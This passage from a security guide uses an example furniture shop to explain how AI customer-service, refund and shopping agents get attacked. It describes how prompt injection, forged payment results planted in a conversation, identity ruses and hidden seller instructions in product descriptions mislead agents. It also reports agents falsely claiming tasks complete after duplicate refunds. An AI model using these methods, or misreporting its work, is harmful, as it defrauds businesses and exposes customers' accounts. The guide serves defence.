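Developers can leave fields out of queries by hand when they write every query, but not when the model writes them, because nobody knows in advance which columns it will combine. Summers and colleagues proposed data-flow control for this case in December 2025. Their rule for prompt injection is that "unsanitized data should not flow into the prompt", and the database enforces it however the model phrases the query.

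The method relies on provenance, a record of which stored rows contributed to each row of a result. Every table gets a column called `sanitized`. Anything a user or an agent writes starts as false, and becomes true only after a check, such as a review by a person. An administrator then adds a policy for each table:

```
POLICY OVER reviews
CONSTRAINT bool_and(sanitized)
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

Whenever a query uses the reviews table, the database checks all the reviews behind each result row and drops the row before the model can read it if any of them is unsanitised. Joining the reviews to another table or renaming a column makes no difference, because the policy applies to the underlying reviews however the query is worded.

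*Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that keeping a full record of provenance, or where data came from, can slow queries more than 10,000-fold. The researchers avoid this by rewriting each query so that it checks provenance as it runs. In *Data Flow Control*, Summers and Wu (2026) report almost no slowdown on five database systems. The same approach can keep one customer's records out of a chatbot's answers to another customer.

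The simple policy blocks too much. If a lamp has 40 reviews and one is unsanitised, a query for its average star rating returns nothing, even though a number can't contain an instruction. Anyone could hide a lamp's rating by posting a new review. To avoid this, the furniture shop would have to store star ratings and written comments in different tables, and separate order details from delivery notes in the same way.

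The policy also depends on the accuracy of the check that sets `sanitized` to true. The description in the bunq payment looked like ordinary data, so a pattern-matching check might well have passed it. The safest rule is to mark a value as sanitised only when it is a number or an item from a fixed list.

Summers and Wu cover only single queries, but hostile text can pass through several queries and agents before it reaches a prompt. They also leave out queries that depend on something being absent, such as a search for orders with no refund. *Environment Steering* (2026) extends the method to agents' actions. The extended method can return the reason for blocking an action, so that the agent can try another way. For the furniture shop's customer chats, fixed queries already provide most of this protection and are simpler. Data-flow control would be more useful for the shop's own analysts,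 who need freeform SQL across tables containing text from customers and sellers.

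## Verifying the customer before changing an account

Row permissions limit a chat to the logged-in customer's records, but they don't help once a thief has logged in as that customer. A thief can gain that access by changing the account's contact details. An email change costs the shop nothing, so a builder might guard it less carefully than an $89 refund, but whoever controls the new address can reset the password. GitLab's *Double-confirmation on email change*, a security report on the software platform's issue tracker, therefore proposes that the owner approve the change from the old address.

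At the furniture shop, the thief could read past orders, which include the owner's home address, and buy sofas with a stored card. A new phone number is just as useful to a thief if the shop sends login codes by text. A new delivery address can divert goods the owner has already paid for, though it doesn't give the thief access to the account.

### The Instagram account thefts

In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Strangers soon used an AI-assisted recovery tool to take over Instagram accounts.

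Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a flaw in account recovery. People who were locked out of their accounts could ask a tool to email them a password reset link, but the system didn't properly check that the address they gave was the one on the account. A stranger could therefore name someone else's account, receive the link and choose a new password.

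The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by a breach on 17 April, which Meta discovered more than six weeks later, on 31 May. The number of thefts may be lower because, according to SecurityWeek, Meta's count could include owners who reset their own passwords. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal Meta documents listing about 34,000 affected accounts, 20,000 of which were breached. The thieves changed the usernames of more than 3,500 accounts and posted political messages from the Obama White House's old account.

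Two-factor login, which asks for a second proof such as a texted code after the password, seems to have protected the accounts that used it. Meta says the thieves could log in only where the owner hadn't turned it on. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the hackers who published the method also said it failed against protected accounts. The two sides had little reason to coordinate, so the claim is fairly credible. But two-factor login stopped the thieves only after the faulty reset, and it doesn't help customers who never turn it on.

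Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the thefts, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the affected users prove their identity again. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool.

### A persuaded chatbot or a missing check

Early reports said that hackers had tricked the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as open to persuasion as human support staff. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security, 2026) also describes a tricked chatbot, but includes Meta's explanation that the tool worked as intended and the bug was in "a separate code path".

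The attackers' videos support Meta's explanation because they show a plain request with no elaborate deception. Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly counted as a prompt injection and blamed the decision to let a support bot complete an account takeover. But Meta had just introduced a customer service agent for other businesses, so it had a commercial reason to clear the AI of blame, and outsiders can't inspect the code to check its explanation. Even if Meta is right, the design was flawed because it let an address typed by a stranger reach the reset function.

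A builder doesn't need to settle it, because the same server-side check works in both cases:

```
send_reset_link(account, email)   # unsafe: the chat supplies the address
send_reset_link(account)          # the software uses the address on file
```

With the second version, the chatbot can't send the link to the thief even if the thief fully persuades it. But an honest customer who has lost access to the old mailbox can't receive the link either. For that customer, the shop needs a separate procedure that doesn't depend on the chatbot's judgement.

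### Leaving identity checks to the model

Models are unreliable at checking identity even when nobody uses a clever attack. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave retail agents 93 tasks in which a simulated customer supplied a real account's email address but the wrong name. The agent had to notice the mismatch before revealing or changing anything. Success rates ranged from 12% for gpt-oss-120b to 73% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents missed completely unrelated names as often as similar ones. Lyu and colleagues recommend enforcing identity checks in the tool or the programming interface behind it.

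An agent can also refuse a request and still help an attacker by revealing which detail was wrong. A caller who learns that only the phone number was wrong knows what to look for next. In *VAmoS Bench*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven voice agents on calls to a fictional bank, with the verification rules written in the prompt. The agents correctly handled all 33 calls in which the caller tried a branch-manager ruse to skip verification, but only 13 of the 33 in which the caller probed for which detail they had got wrong.

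The same team moved the check into the tool's code for a later test, *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), set at a utility company. The tool blocked account access until the caller passed the check, didn't say which detail had failed and locked after three failures. Agents respected the restriction in 99.0% of calls. The two tests used different tasks, and a call in which nobody was ever verified could count as a success, so the results aren't directly comparable. The team also works for Veris AI, which runs the platform used for the tests. The design is still sound, because a model can't leak a detail that the tool never returns.

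A strict check is still weak if it relies on facts a stranger could find. The utility accepted a postal code or the amount of the last bill as its final proof. A sample bank policy in *τ-Knowledge* (2026), another agent benchmark, accepts any two of a customer's birth date, email address, phone number and home address. A discarded delivery label might show two of these. US telecoms rules (eCFR, *Privacy of Customer Information*) forbid carriers from relying on such biographical or account information when they give customers online access. Those rules don't apply to a furniture shop, but the shop can follow them by sending a code to a contact already on file.

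### Senders, addresses and attempt limits

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug-bounty company Intigriti, earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends by reporting flaws in customer service agents and related systems. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes the findings, which De Ceukelaire presented at the DEF CON 34 security conference. The cases don't show how common these flaws are, but several involve how a company decides who is contacting it.

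Some agents trusted the From line of an email. The sender can write anything there, and the mail system's checks may cover a different address from the one the agent uses to find the account. Display names in chat services are similarly unreliable. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent on Discord spotted an impostor by checking the account's permanent ID, but in a new channel it accepted the owner's display name as proof of identity.

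The furniture shop should treat every email as a request from a stranger, reply only to the address on file, and ask the customer to log in. Verifying the sender isn't enough, because an automatic reply from the customer's real mailbox can repeat someone else's words.

Another flaw arises when two programs read the same email address differently. Email standards allow some unusual forms, and in one case the mail system read an address as the attacker's while the company's server read it as the victim's. The attacker therefore passed the normal verification check and received the victim's profile. The shop can prevent this by converting each address to one standard form, rejecting anything unusual and looking up the account once. Every later step should use the account number from that lookup, as the tools in *VAmoS Part Deux* do.

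Attempt limits also failed when companies tied the count to something the person guessing could change. One agent counted guesses separately for each spelling of an email address, so writing the same address differently allowed more guesses. Phone systems could reset the count when the caller rang again. De Ceukelaire took over one account by guessing the last four digits of a social security number. A caller limited to three guesses at a four-digit number has a 0.03% chance of success, but a caller with no limit can try all 10,000 combinations.

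The remedy is to count failed attempts per account across chat, email and phone. The secret should also be harder to guess. *Digital Identity Guidelines*, a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard by Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, requires recovery codes of at least six random digits. Three guesses at a six-digit code have a three-in-a-million chance of success. But a shared limit on failed attempts lets a stranger lock an account on purpose, so the furniture shop should lock only sensitive changes and leave ordinary login open.

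### A procedure for the furniture shop

A customer who logged in an hour ago has to prove their identity again before making a sensitive change, because someone else may have taken over the session. The customer can request the change in the chat but has to complete it on an ordinary web page. The intake agent's form records only the type of change, and the software then opens the page, where the customer enters the new details and a code that no model reads. Hostile text in a chat can then at most open a page that the customer didn't ask for. Developers can also remove the data agent's permission to update contact details and delivery addresses.

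| Change | Fresh proof | When it takes effect | How the owner can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Code to the phone on file, then a code to the new address | After three days | Cancel within three days; ask staff to restore it for 30 days |
| Phone number | Code to the email address on file, then a code to the new number | After three days | Same as for email |
| Password | Reset link to the email address on file | At once | Freeze the account and reset again |
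| Delivery address for an open order | Code to the phone or email address on file | At once, but the order waits 24 hours before dispatch | Restore the old address before dispatch |

Where possible, the code goes to a contact that the customer isn't changing, so a thief who controls only the mailbox can't replace the email address. If the account has no phone number, the code goes to the old email address, which gives less protection. The code sent to the new address proves only that the address works and belongs to the person making the request. NIST likewise requires a confirmation code before a new recovery address can be used.

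A thief could try to get around this by using the mailbox to approve a new phone number, then using that phone to approve a new email address. The shop can block the second change by refusing approvals from any contact added in the past 30 days. Under the telecoms rules, an address likewise counts as established only after 30 days on the account.

The shop should send notice of every change to all the contact details it already held. The publishing software WordPress has emailed the old address since 2015, when *Changeset 32820* (markjaquith, 2015) added the notice to expose silent takeovers. The telecoms rules forbid sending the notice to the new contact details, and NIST requires instructions for anyone who disputes the change. An owner who is asleep may see the notice too late, so changes to contact details wait three days. That figure is a judgement, and a shop that sees many disputes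 could lengthen the wait.

The link in the notice should freeze the change without logging anyone in. Some customers change their email address because a thief has broken into the old mailbox, and that thief will receive the notice. If the link gave control of the account to whoever clicked it, the thief could take it over. Staff can settle a disputed change by sending a code to another established contact. They can use the same tool as the chatbot, so that a persuasive caller can't talk them into skipping this check.

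Stored cards need one more limit, because a thief who controls the mailbox can still reset the password. For 30 days after any change listed in the table, the shop should ask for the full card number again before it charges a stored card for an order to a new address. Under a comparable US rule in the eCFR, a card issuer that receives a request for a replacement card within 30 days of an address change must notify the cardholder at the old address or by another agreed route, or check the change some other way.

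A few customers will have lost access to both their email address and their phone number. The furniture shop could offer customers a recovery code at sign-up to keep offline, which NIST allows. A customer without a code should open a new account. The shop can still deliver any open order to its original address and send any refund it owes to the original card, so it doesn't have to give the old account to someone it can't identify.

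## Taking payments and issuing refunds

A customer who has proved their identity can still try to get goods without paying. In July 2026, the security company Akamai showed how a chatbot could allow this, using an invented travel assistant called Varda. Varda's main agent can search for flights, take payments and issue tickets. Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, explains that the model had instructions not to issue a ticket without a successful payment on record.

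The model checked no record other than the conversation, so when Amit added a made-up payment result to it, the model treated the result as real. It then sent the booking service a request for a $602.24 ticket, along with the made-up transaction number. The booking service could not check whether that number belonged to a real payment, because the design left that check to the agent, so it issued a ticket that nobody had paid for.

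Varda isn't a real product and Amit gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows how the flaw works but not how common it is. Akamai also sells a filter, Firewall for AI, which Amit recommends using alongside checks in the tools. The filter might catch some of these attacks, but looking up the transaction number in the payments database would catch every invented number.

Online shops had this flaw long before they had agents. OWASP's *Test Payment Functionality* describes sites that send customers to a "success" page after they pay, then treat a visit to that page as proof of payment. A customer who opens the page directly may get the goods without paying.

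The same rule fixes both systems. The model may propose a transaction, but ordinary code decides whether it is valid. As in the action selector pattern, the model chooses from a short list of requests. The code looks up prices, payments and ownership in records that neither the customer nor the model can edit.

### Checks on a sale

The furniture shop's payment agent used to charge cards directly. Now it can only start a checkout, and the customer then confirms the total on a payment page. In the pseudocode below, `require` stops the transaction if a condition is false, and `session.customer` is the account number from the login system.

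```
start_checkout(basket, code):
    in one database transaction:
        for each line in basket:
            require line.quantity is a whole number above zero
            line.price = catalogue price of line.product
        total = sum of (price × quantity) + delivery charge
        if there is a code:
            total = total - check_discount(code, basket)
        order = save(session.customer, basket, total, currency, "unpaid")
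    return link to the payment page for this order
```

The agent supplies product numbers, quantities and perhaps a discount code, but never a price. If the planner agreed to sell a $1,200 sofa for one dollar, as the Chevrolet dealership's bot did with a car, the checkout would still charge $1,200. The quantity check closes an old loophole that let customers lower the total by ordering negative quantities. Without it, a basket with one $1,200 sofa and minus 13 lamps at $89 each would total $43.

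The customer's confirmation matters because hostile text could still lead an agent to fill the basket. When a customer's own AI agent does the buying, nobody may be present to confirm the total, so the agent needs a signed mandate instead.

The shop sends nothing until the payment processor, the company that handles the card payment, reports that the customer has paid:

```
on_payment_notice(notice):
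    require the processor's signature on notice is genuine
    payment = ask the processor about notice.payment_id
    require payment.status == "succeeded"
    in one database transaction:
        order = lock order(payment.order_id)
        require payment.amount == order.total
        require payment.currency == order.currency
        require payment.id has not been used
        mark order as paid and payment.id as used
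        add order to the dispatch queue
```

The processor's server sends this notice directly to the shop's server, so neither an agent nor the customer's browser handles it. Sample code from the processor Stripe rejects a notice with an invalid signature. OWASP's *Secure Integration of Third-Party Payment Gateways Cheat Sheet* recommends also asking the processor for the payment's status, then checking that the amount, currency and order match.

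A payment with a real transaction number must also match the order, the amount and the currency. Without the order check, a customer could use one $89 payment for two separate lamp orders. Without the amount check, a customer could pay the price of a lamp and receive a sofa. The furniture shop also sells in euros, so without the currency check, a customer could pay 1,200 units of a weaker currency for a €1,200 sofa.

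Payment processors sometimes send the same notice twice, so the shop keeps a record of used payments to avoid shipping an order twice. If both copies arrive at the same moment, the shop might check both before it records the payment as used, and ship twice anyway. A lock prevents this by making the shop finish processing one copy before it starts on the other.

The order must also stay fixed once checkout begins. Otherwise a customer could start paying for a lamp, add a sofa, and have the shop mark both as paid. A customer who changes the basket gets a new order with a new total.

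### Checks on a discount

The payment agent can submit a code but can't invent a discount or choose its size:

```
check_discount(code, basket):
    rule = lock discount(code)          # stops if the code does not exist
    require today is within the rule's dates
    require the rule covers goods in this basket
    require the basket's price before discount >= rule.minimum_spend
    require rule has uses left
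    require session.customer has not used it before
    reserve one use for this order
    return the reduction set by the rule
```

The checkout runs these checks on the final basket, because a code that applied earlier may no longer apply. Suppose a code takes $100 off orders of at least $1,250, and a customer uses it on a $1,200 sofa and an $89 lamp. If the customer then removes the lamp and the software keeps the discount, the sofa costs $1,100 instead of $1,200.

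Reserving a single-use discount code for one checkout stops another from using it at the same time. The shop can release the code if the customer doesn't pay within an hour. It should also limit failed attempts per account, since customers could otherwise use the chatbot to guess valid codes. Codes should be random, because a customer who receives SORRY10 may well try SORRY20.

### Checks on a refund

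A refund tool needs even fewer inputs from the agent. If an order has several items, the form has to identify the one to refund. The pseudocode calls each item a unit, so two identical lamps are two units.

```
request_refund(order_id, unit, reason):
    in one database transaction:
        order = lock order(order_id)
        require order.customer == session.customer
        require unit belongs to order
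        if unit already has a refund: return its status
        require order.payment has no open bank dispute
        require policy allows this reason today,
            or staff have approved a refund for this unit
        amount = price the customer paid for unit
        require order.refunded + amount <= order.paid
        lock today's refund total for the shop
        if today's total + amount > daily_cap: pass to staff and stop
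        add amount to order.refunded and to today's total
        save refund(unit, amount, new random key, "pending")
    send refund(order.payment, amount, key) to the processor
```

The refund amount comes from the order rather than the catalogue because the catalogue price may have changed or the customer may have used a discount. Someone who paid $1,080 for a sofa during a sale should get $1,080 back.

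The refund tool has no field for a card or bank account. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* explains that refunds can go only to the original payment method and can't total more than the original charge. A thief who takes over a customer's account therefore can't send its refunds to another card. If a customer says the original card has expired, the shop should still refund it, because the issuer will usually credit the replacement. A few refunds fail, sometimes weeks later. Staff can arrange another payment only after the processor reports the failure.

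The payment processor can't check a refund against the shop's return policy or confirm which customer is in the chat, so the shop has to do both. The shop also needs its own limits on store credit, because store credit never passes through the processor.

Stripe warns that with some bank debits, a customer who disputes a payment may be credited twice if the shop issues a refund while the bank is also reversing the payment. The check for an open dispute catches most of these cases, but a customer can still open a dispute after the refund has gone out.

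### Retrying without paying twice

Suppose a customer buys two lamps for $178 and one arrives broken. The shop's payment agent asks the processor to refund $89, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent can't tell whether the refund went through, so it tries again. The processor's limit on total refunds won't stop the second refund, because the two together equal the original charge.

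Payment processors use an idempotency key, a unique label, to recognize repeated copies of the same request. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the processor saves its first response and returns it whenever the same key arrives again, but rejects the repeated key if the details of the request have changed. Stripe may delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and a retry after deletion would count as a new request.

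The furniture shop therefore saves the refund and its key before contacting the processor. If the agent requests the same refund again, the tool finds the existing one and returns its status. A background program uses the saved key to resend any refund request the processor hasn't answered. After a day, the program should check whether the processor already has the refund before resending it.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) suggests calculating the idempotency key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its details and the time, rounded to a fixed interval. An agent's retries within the same interval then share a key, which doesn't have to be stored. But a retry in the next interval or from a different agent gets a new key, so a saved record for each unit is safer for refunds.

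The model shouldn't manage the keys. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tested agents whose actions succeeded but whose confirmations got lost. Frontier models told to act exactly once repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, while weaker models did so in 18%. In another comparison, letting agents attach a key to every action that changed something cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. All the remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second. Agents reported the task complete in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, so the shop wouldn't learn about most double refunds from the agent.

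An optional key leaves the same gap in a payment protocol. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a checkout interface that required a key for ordinary web requests but not for requests through its agent tools. The proposed repair makes the key mandatory and ties it to the caller, the checkout session and the content of the request. Tying the key to the caller also stops one customer from using another's key to retrieve a saved answer.

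### Keeping card numbers out of prompts and logs

None of these tools needs a card number. With a hosted payment page, the processor collects the number on its own site or in a frame inside the shop's page. The shop receives a token, a value that stands for the card in later requests to that processor. A thief who copies the token doesn't learn the card number.

Hosted pages also reduce the shop's work under PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle card payments. OWASP's testing guide counts 22 requirements for a shop that uses a hosted page or frame, against 329 for one that collects card details itself. The numbers change between versions of the standard, but the difference remains large.

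The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), which publishes the standard, says businesses can't send unprotected card numbers over chat or other messaging channels, even internally (*Can unencrypted PANs be sent over e-mail, instant messaging, SMS, or chat?*, 2025). Businesses may still ask for card details in a chat, but the channel and its supporting systems then have to meet the standard (PCI SSC, *Are entities allowed to request that cardholder data be provided*, 2025). For the furniture shop, that could include the intake agent, the chat logs and the model provider.

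Some customers will type their card number without being asked. PCI SSC (2012) advises either removing the number before replying or moving the customer to another channel. The furniture shop can have ordinary code scan each message before any model or log receives it. The code looks for digit sequences of the right length that pass the payment card checksum, removes them and shows a link to the payment page. It will miss a number split across several messages or shown in a photo, so the shop also needs a way to delete card numbers from its logs.

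The council's newest AI guidance, *Security Considerations for AI Systems*, appeared in October 2026. It recommends using encrypted data or tokens where possible and keeping sensitive payment information out of logs, according to Help Net Security's *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (2026). If an agent can read unprotected card data, a person should approve every action involving that data. An agent that has tokens and a tool for turning them back into card numbers counts as having access to the numbers. The guidance is advisory, and PCI SSC (2026) says its formal standards take precedence.

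PCI SSC's *AI Principles* also recommends logging prompts and, where possible, the model's reasoning, so that investigators can trace what an AI system did. A shop can follow both recommendations only if it keeps card numbers out of prompts, since a full log would otherwise copy them.

A token protects the card number, but an attacker can still mislead an agent into making a purchase if the agent holds both the token and a tool that charges it. PCI SSC suggests limiting how much can be charged to a token, how often, and by which shops. The furniture shop also keeps tokens out of prompts. Its payment agent supplies an order number, and the code finds the token after the customer has confirmed the total.

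### What a spending cap changes

Server-side checks can't determine whether every refund is deserved, so the shop also needs to limit how much its agents can pay out. Suppose a trick for winning refunds spreads online, and customers of the shop's euro site try it 4,000 times in one day. It works 0.5% of the time, and each success costs the shop €120:

4,000 × 0.005 × €120 = €2,400

The next table shows how two kinds of cap affect the loss from 4,000 attempts. The per-refund cap sends larger claims to staff, so the calculation assumes that dishonest customers switch to goods worth €50. The shop-wide cap stops automatic refunds once they total €4,000 in a day.

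| Attempts that succeed | No cap | Cap of €50 per refund | Shop-wide cap of €4,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | €2,400 | €1,000 | Up to €2,400 |
| 5% | €24,000 | €10,000 | Up to €4,000 |
| 50% | €240,000 | €100,000 | Up to €4,000 |

The shop-wide cap does little against the smallest attack, but it helps far more if attacks succeed more often than the shop expected, perhaps after a change of model. The per-refund cap reduces every loss by the same proportion but sets no upper limit on the total.

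Honest customers' refunds also count toward the shop-wide cap of €4,000 a day. If their automatic refunds normally come to €3,000 a day, the smallest attack brings the total to €5,400. The last €1,400 of claims then go to staff, and some of those come from customers who did receive a broken lamp. The shop should tell these customers that a person will review their claim rather than refuse it, which could break consumer law. A cap much closer to €3,000 would delay refunds on ordinary busy days, and one far above €4,000 would allow larger thefts.

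The daily cap also misses slow theft. Five false €120 refunds a day would add €600 to the €3,000 of honest refunds. The total would stay below the cap, but the false refunds would cost €18,000 over 30 days. A limit on each customer's automatic refunds would catch someone who claims repeatedly, but not 150 people who each make one false claim.

### Lies that pass every check

A customer who falsely says that a lamp arrived broken can get a refund even when the code in `request_refund` works correctly. The customer passes every check because they own the order, paid for the lamp, are claiming within 30 days and have never had a refund for it. The money goes back to the original card.

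AI image tools have made such claims easier to support. The founder of a UK ceramics firm suspected that a customer's photo of a smashed mug was fake because the fragments "didn't even add up to make a mug", according to Media Drum World's *Shops face AI-faked photos of ‘broken’ goods in refund claims* (2026). The firm asked for more pictures and heard nothing back, though nobody has shown that the customer lied. In a clearer case, a Chinese court convicted a man of fraud for using AI-made photos of rotten fruit to get more than 100 refunds, according to Xiao (肖, 2026) in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*. He resold the fruit, which was undamaged. It was worth just over 16,000 yuan, or roughly 160 yuan per claim, so a cap on large refunds might not have stopped him.

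Software that detects fake images is a weak basis for refusing a refund. Hannah Marriott of Cardiff Business School warns in Media Drum World's report that these tools make mistakes, and says the simplest answer is to ask for the item back. Sellers can also ask for live evidence. The bedding company Boll & Branch invited a customer who had sent suspicious photos to show the torn sheets on a video call, and the customer never replied, according to Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge*.

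If collecting an $89 lamp costs the furniture shop $15, asking for every lamp back saves money only when more than about 17% of claims are false. Modern Retail cites an industry estimate that about 14% of all retail returns are fraudulent, but that figure covers many kinds of fraud, so the rate for broken lamps could be quite different. If the rate were similar, collecting every lamp would cost slightly more than it saved, unless the request itself deterred dishonest customers.

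The furniture shop can instead refund a customer's first small damage claim automatically and ask for the goods back on any later claim within a year. It can also ask for the goods back on a random share of first claims, so that nobody can count on keeping the lamp. A person should approve large refunds, and for a $1,200 sofa the shop can send someone to inspect the damage before it pays.

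## Accepting orders from customers' own AI agents

The furniture shop asks customers to confirm the total on its payment page, which works when a person is looking at the page. If a customer sends an AI agent to shop, the agent can click "confirm" itself. The click then doesn't show that the customer agreed to pay, so the shop needs other proof of what the customer authorised.

Messages from a customer's agent are also untrusted text. A login can show whose agent it is, but the agent may have just read a hostile web page. The shop's intake agent should turn the customer's agent's requests into the same fixed forms it uses for requests from people.

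The customer's agent faces the same danger from the shop, because outside sellers write some of the product descriptions it reads. The shop can answer the agent from the read-only copy of the catalogue, which omits those descriptions, but then the agent can't learn details found only in them, such as how a fabric feels.

### An order under AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides the missing proof through mandates, which are signed records of what a customer authorised an agent to buy or pay. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2, which added support for purchases made while the customer is away, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that creates open standards. AP2 covers only authorisation, so a separate commerce protocol, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol, handles catalogues and baskets.

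AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles, and one company may play several of them:

- **Shopping agent:** finds products, fills the basket and places the order for the customer.
- **Merchant:** sells the goods and sets the price. Here this is the furniture shop.
- **Credential provider:** holds the customer's payment methods, as a digital wallet does, and releases one for a particular purchase.
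- **Merchant payment processor:** takes the payment for the shop.
- **Trusted surface:** a screen that shows the customer what they are authorising and records their consent. It can't use a language model.

Suppose the shop's $1,200 sofa is on sale for $1,080, and a customer asks their agent to buy it. The agent puts the sofa in a basket, and the shop digitally signs a cart and returns it. The agent then drafts two mandates for the trusted surface, which might be an app on the customer's phone. The customer reads both and approves them with a fingerprint.

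| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| What it authorises | Buying this cart | Paying $1,080 to this shop from a named card |
| Who checks it | The shop | The credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network |
| Possible limits if the customer is away | One sofa, grey or green, from this shop | At most $1,100, paid only to this shop |

Both mandates contain the same hash, a short code that software calculates from the signed cart. Changing anything in the cart produces a different code. AP2 calls the code `checkout_hash` in one mandate and `transaction_id` in the other:

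checkout_hash = transaction_id = hash(signed cart)

A thief who stole the payment mandate couldn't use it to buy another sofa, because the new cart's hash wouldn't match. The shared hash also lets the protocol keep the two mandates in separate records, so the card company doesn't need to see what the customer bought, but investigators can match the mandates in a dispute.

The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop compares the hash with the cart it signed, then asks the processor to take $1,080. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

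According to AP2's specification, a customer who is present to approve the final cart can often use an ordinary checkout instead. The furniture shop could therefore send those customers to its existing payment page and use mandates only when the customer is away.

### When the customer is away

Now suppose the sofa still costs $1,200, and the customer tells the agent to buy it in grey or green if the price falls to $1,100. No cart exists yet, so the customer signs "open" mandates that contain limits and the agent's public key. Only an agent with the matching private key can use them.

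When the sale starts, the agent fills a cart and the shop signs it. The agent writes "closed" mandates for that cart, signs them with its own key and presents them alongside the open ones. The shop checks that the cart contains one sofa in an accepted colour. It has to rely on the credential provider to check the $1,100 limit, because that limit appears only in the payment mandate.

Under AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a shop that can't tell whether a cart meets a limit returns an error, and the customer can then approve the final cart personally. The shop can also reply that it doesn't accept mandates for certain purchases made while the customer is absent, such as a $1,200 sofa.

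The shop also has to decide whose signature to trust on the open mandates. The customer may sign with a digital credential that a third party issued, or the agent's provider may sign after collecting the customer's consent. In the second case, the provider's claim is the shop's only evidence that the customer agreed, so the shop needs a list of providers it trusts.

### What a valid signature leaves exposed

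AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 relies on limits to contain the damage. A misled agent might choose the worse of two sofas, but it can't spend $5,000 if the limit is lower. This works only if the limits match what the customer wanted, and because the agent drafts them, a misled agent could get them wrong.

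In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested how easily hostile text could steer an agent under the earlier version 0.1. They built four agents, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play the shopping agent, merchant, credential provider and payment processor. In each trial, a customer who was present asked for outdoor basketball shoes.

In the first attack, a dishonest seller hid an instruction in a product description telling the agent to rank that product first. The product came first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the customer's request, for example by ignoring a preferred brand. In ten trials without the instruction, the agents never favoured an irrelevant product. The mandates remained valid because nobody had altered anything after signing. A customer who is present can still reject an unsuitable product, but may not notice a better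 one further down the list.

In the second attack, a dishonest user tried to make the system look up someone else's stored details. The system exposed another account's data in two of ten trials and partly attempted to do so in three more. In one failure, it accepted the user's claim to be another person without checking it. Signed mandates can't prevent this, because the lookup happens before anyone signs. The login system has to supply the customer's identity, as with the furniture shop's own database.

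With only ten trials, two exposures are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The attacks were also handwritten and aimed at one older model. Newer models may ignore such a blunt instruction, but Wang and Mannby's results with forged records suggest that a plausible false claim about a product could still work.

### Forty-eight threats and five demonstrations

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analysed version 0.2 and listed 48 threats. They considered five ways of deploying it:

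- one agent on each side
- one agent on each side, each with its own tool server
- several agents on each side
- a marketplace that sells on behalf of others
- a tool server that both sides share

The furniture shop resembles two of these, because it runs several agents and lists goods from outside sellers.

The team scored each threat separately for every deployment where it applied. They averaged a standard severity score with a score for how much agents make the threat worse, then multiplied by 0.97 because these were demonstrations and not real incidents. For text that misleads an agent before signing, the result was:

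(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

Eight threats reached the high severity range (7.0 to 8.9) in at least one deployment. One person assigned the scores. When eight independent raters scored samples of the threats, 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the same severity band as the original scores.

Averaging can make a serious threat look less urgent. Reusing a mandate has a standard severity of 8.9, higher than that of misleading text, but agents add less to the danger. It scored 6.3 with one agent on each side and 6.7 with several, so it counts as medium. A shop should still guard against it, since a customer could be charged for two sofas if a mandate is reused.

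Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own testbed. Their five demonstrations cover all eight high-rated threats.

| What happened | Weakness | Check that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's $50 limit for a camera became $80 | A prompt, not code, decided when to warn the customer, and the seller's terms justified the higher limit | Code enforces the customer's limit; the trusted surface shows the exact maximum and any missing restriction |
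| A competitor used tools reserved for the credential provider | Tools with similar names; no check on the caller's role | Tie each tool to one server; require a signature that proves the caller's role |
| One shop obtained a payment token belonging to a rival's customer | The credential provider stored all shops' tokens together | Label each token with its shop and check who is asking |
| A purchase fell back to version 0.1 | The agent accepted a near match for AP2's identifying address | Require an exact match and refuse the older version |
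| A fraudster with a stolen card avoided an extra identity check | The payment companies believed risk information written by the fraudster's agent | Accept risk information only if an authorised source has signed it |

The researchers report no success rates, and each demonstration depends on a weakness they specified. The results therefore show what each weakness allows, but not how many real systems will have it. The stolen-card case has some basis in existing code. According to AP2's documentation, the trusted surface should collect risk information for the payment mandate, but Aviv and colleagues found that Google's sample code lets the shopping agent write that information.

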